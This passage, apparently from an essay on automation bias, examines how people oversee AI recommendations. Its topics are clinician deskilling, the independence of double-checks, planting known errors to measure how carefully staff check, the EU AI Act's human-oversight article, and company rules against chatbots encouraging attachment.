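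*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients or the workload may also have changed.

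Neither study tested whether regular practice prevents the decline. Practising on real cases also leads to more errors when the machine is better than the person. If the hospital's staff made 50 of the 1,000 decisions unaided and got 10 per cent of them wrong, compared with 4 per cent when they use the AI, patients would suffer three extra errors. Simulators avoid this risk but require equipment and time. The hospital could instead have staff work through old cases with the AI's advice hidden, which would endanger no one and show managers how well people perform on their own.

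### A second person before an irreversible act

Many proposals for military AI rely on human confirmation. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes that armed forces require human verification before lethal action, examine AI's role in their after-action reports, and have independent boards investigate every AI-related failure. He reports no test of these measures. If accounts of the Lavender system are accurate, human confirmation there took only about 20 seconds per strike.

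A second check helps a great deal if the two people work independently. If each catches 60 per cent of the hospital's 50 errors, together they catch 84 per cent, and 8 errors get through instead of 20. Checking all 1,000 recommendations a second time takes another 8.3 hours, so it makes sense to reserve the second check for irreversible actions. If 20 of the recommendations involve such actions, the second check takes ten minutes.

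It is difficult to keep a second check independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give medicines in a children's hospital, where the rules required a second nurse to check thousands of the doses. The second nurse worked independently about 1 per cent of the time. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the first nurse had given the second some information, such as the dose they expected. For medicines that required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

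Two people can also make the same mistake without talking to each other if both rely on the same source. The personnel preparing to board the Chinese ship could have asked a dozen people to confirm the intelligence report, but all of them would have seen the same wrong cargo in the same familiar format. It would have been more useful to check the cargo manifest. Similarly, a person confirming a chatbot's answer needs the original evidence and should see it before the chatbot's summary.

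This measure treats overreliance as an organisational problem, and it would work the same way for a plain alarm as for a talking robot.

### When checking becomes a habit

Even if the hospital's staff catch 60 per cent of errors, 97 of every 100 checks catch no error. After a few weeks, a nurse may still open the record and tick the box but no longer read the numbers, like Bainbridge's operators who filled in their logs without noticing what they wrote. If the share of errors caught falls back to 20 per cent, the hospital gains nothing from the 8.3 hours spent on checks, and its record of 1,000 completed checks gives false reassurance.

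Checking every recommendation becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If only 5 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the same 8.3 hours of checking catch two extra errors, at more than four hours each, and staff have even less reason to expect an error. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since Ibrahim and colleagues warn that more capable systems make more convincing mistakes. The hospital might then do better to abandon universal checks and concentrate on doubtful or irreversible cases.

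Managers could look for careless checking by monitoring how often each person accepts the system's advice. The software can record this automatically, but acceptance rates are a poor measure of how well people check. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, staff who catch 20 per cent of the errors and reject nothing else accept 99 per cent of recommendations, while staff who catch 60 per cent accept 97 per cent. Chance alone could easily produce that difference over 100 recommendations. Two people with the same rate can also differ greatly in skill, since one may reject advice that is incorrect and the other may reject advice at random. Employees who know that managers distrust high acceptance rates can also protect themselves by rejecting some good advice.

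Planting errors gives a much clearer measure. Airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. The hospital could insert 20 recommendations it knows to be wrong among the 1,000 and withdraw any that staff accept, before they affect a patient. Someone who catches 20 per cent of errors will find about 4 of the 20, and someone who catches 60 per cent will find about 12. The extra checks take ten minutes and give people practice at finding errors. If the hospital also plants correct recommendations, managers can calculate d′ and c to learn whether a person needs help judging advice or is too ready to accept it.

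A planted error could reach a real treatment, so the method suits settings with a delay between approval and action. It may also annoy staff, who could start to see every odd recommendation as another test.

### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some AI used to manage critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

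The article doesn't mention human-like design, and it fits the view that automation itself is the problem. The article's weakness is its emphasis on awareness. The doctors in Pakistan were presumably aware that AI can be wrong, but this didn't protect them. A manufacturer could try to satisfy the clause with a paragraph in the manual, although a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that overseers catch planted errors.

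Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. The rule makes independent confirmation a legal requirement, but it faces the difficulty that Westbrook and colleagues observed, because two officers who look at the same match on the same screen may not be checking it independently.

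These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and it leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, which is why EASA is writing its own rules.

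Other provisions deal directly with machines that seem human. The Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. New York requires operators of AI companions to remind users every three hours during continued use that they are not communicating with a human. As Freire and colleagues note, these laws concern whether people know they are talking to a machine. People in a cockpit or control room almost always know this.

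### Company rules against encouraging affection

Some companies have gone further than the law. Under SAP's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Policy* (2022), chatbots and other systems that deal directly with people must not encourage users to develop "attachment and/or empathy" towards them, and must make clear that their social interaction is simulated. SAP also undertook to provide the confidence level of a particular output if required. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later wording, "affection and/or empathy", collected early in 2026 for a survey of what 200 of the world's largest companies publish about AI risks. Of the top 100, 32 per cent did not publicly acknowledge any AI risks.

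The third version of SAP's *Global AI Ethics Policy* (2026) took effect in June. It prohibits AI intended to deceive or unfairly manipulate people, and requires the company to monitor its systems for as long as they are in use.

A maker of accounting software would lose very little by following a rule against encouraging affection. The loss would be greater for a product whose users need to report their worries, if warmth makes them more willing to do so. The rule's safety benefit is uncertain because nobody has shown that people at work check a system less when they are fond of it. The rule is also hard to enforce without a test of what counts as encouragement. SAP could measure users' attachment to two versions of an assistant and choose the one that produced less, but it would still need to find out whether those users made better decisions.

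Such a policy can govern only what the manufacturer does. SAP makes its customers solely responsible for using its systems as intended. Employees can also become attached to a product that does nothing to encourage attachment, as some bomb-disposal crews became attached to their robots.
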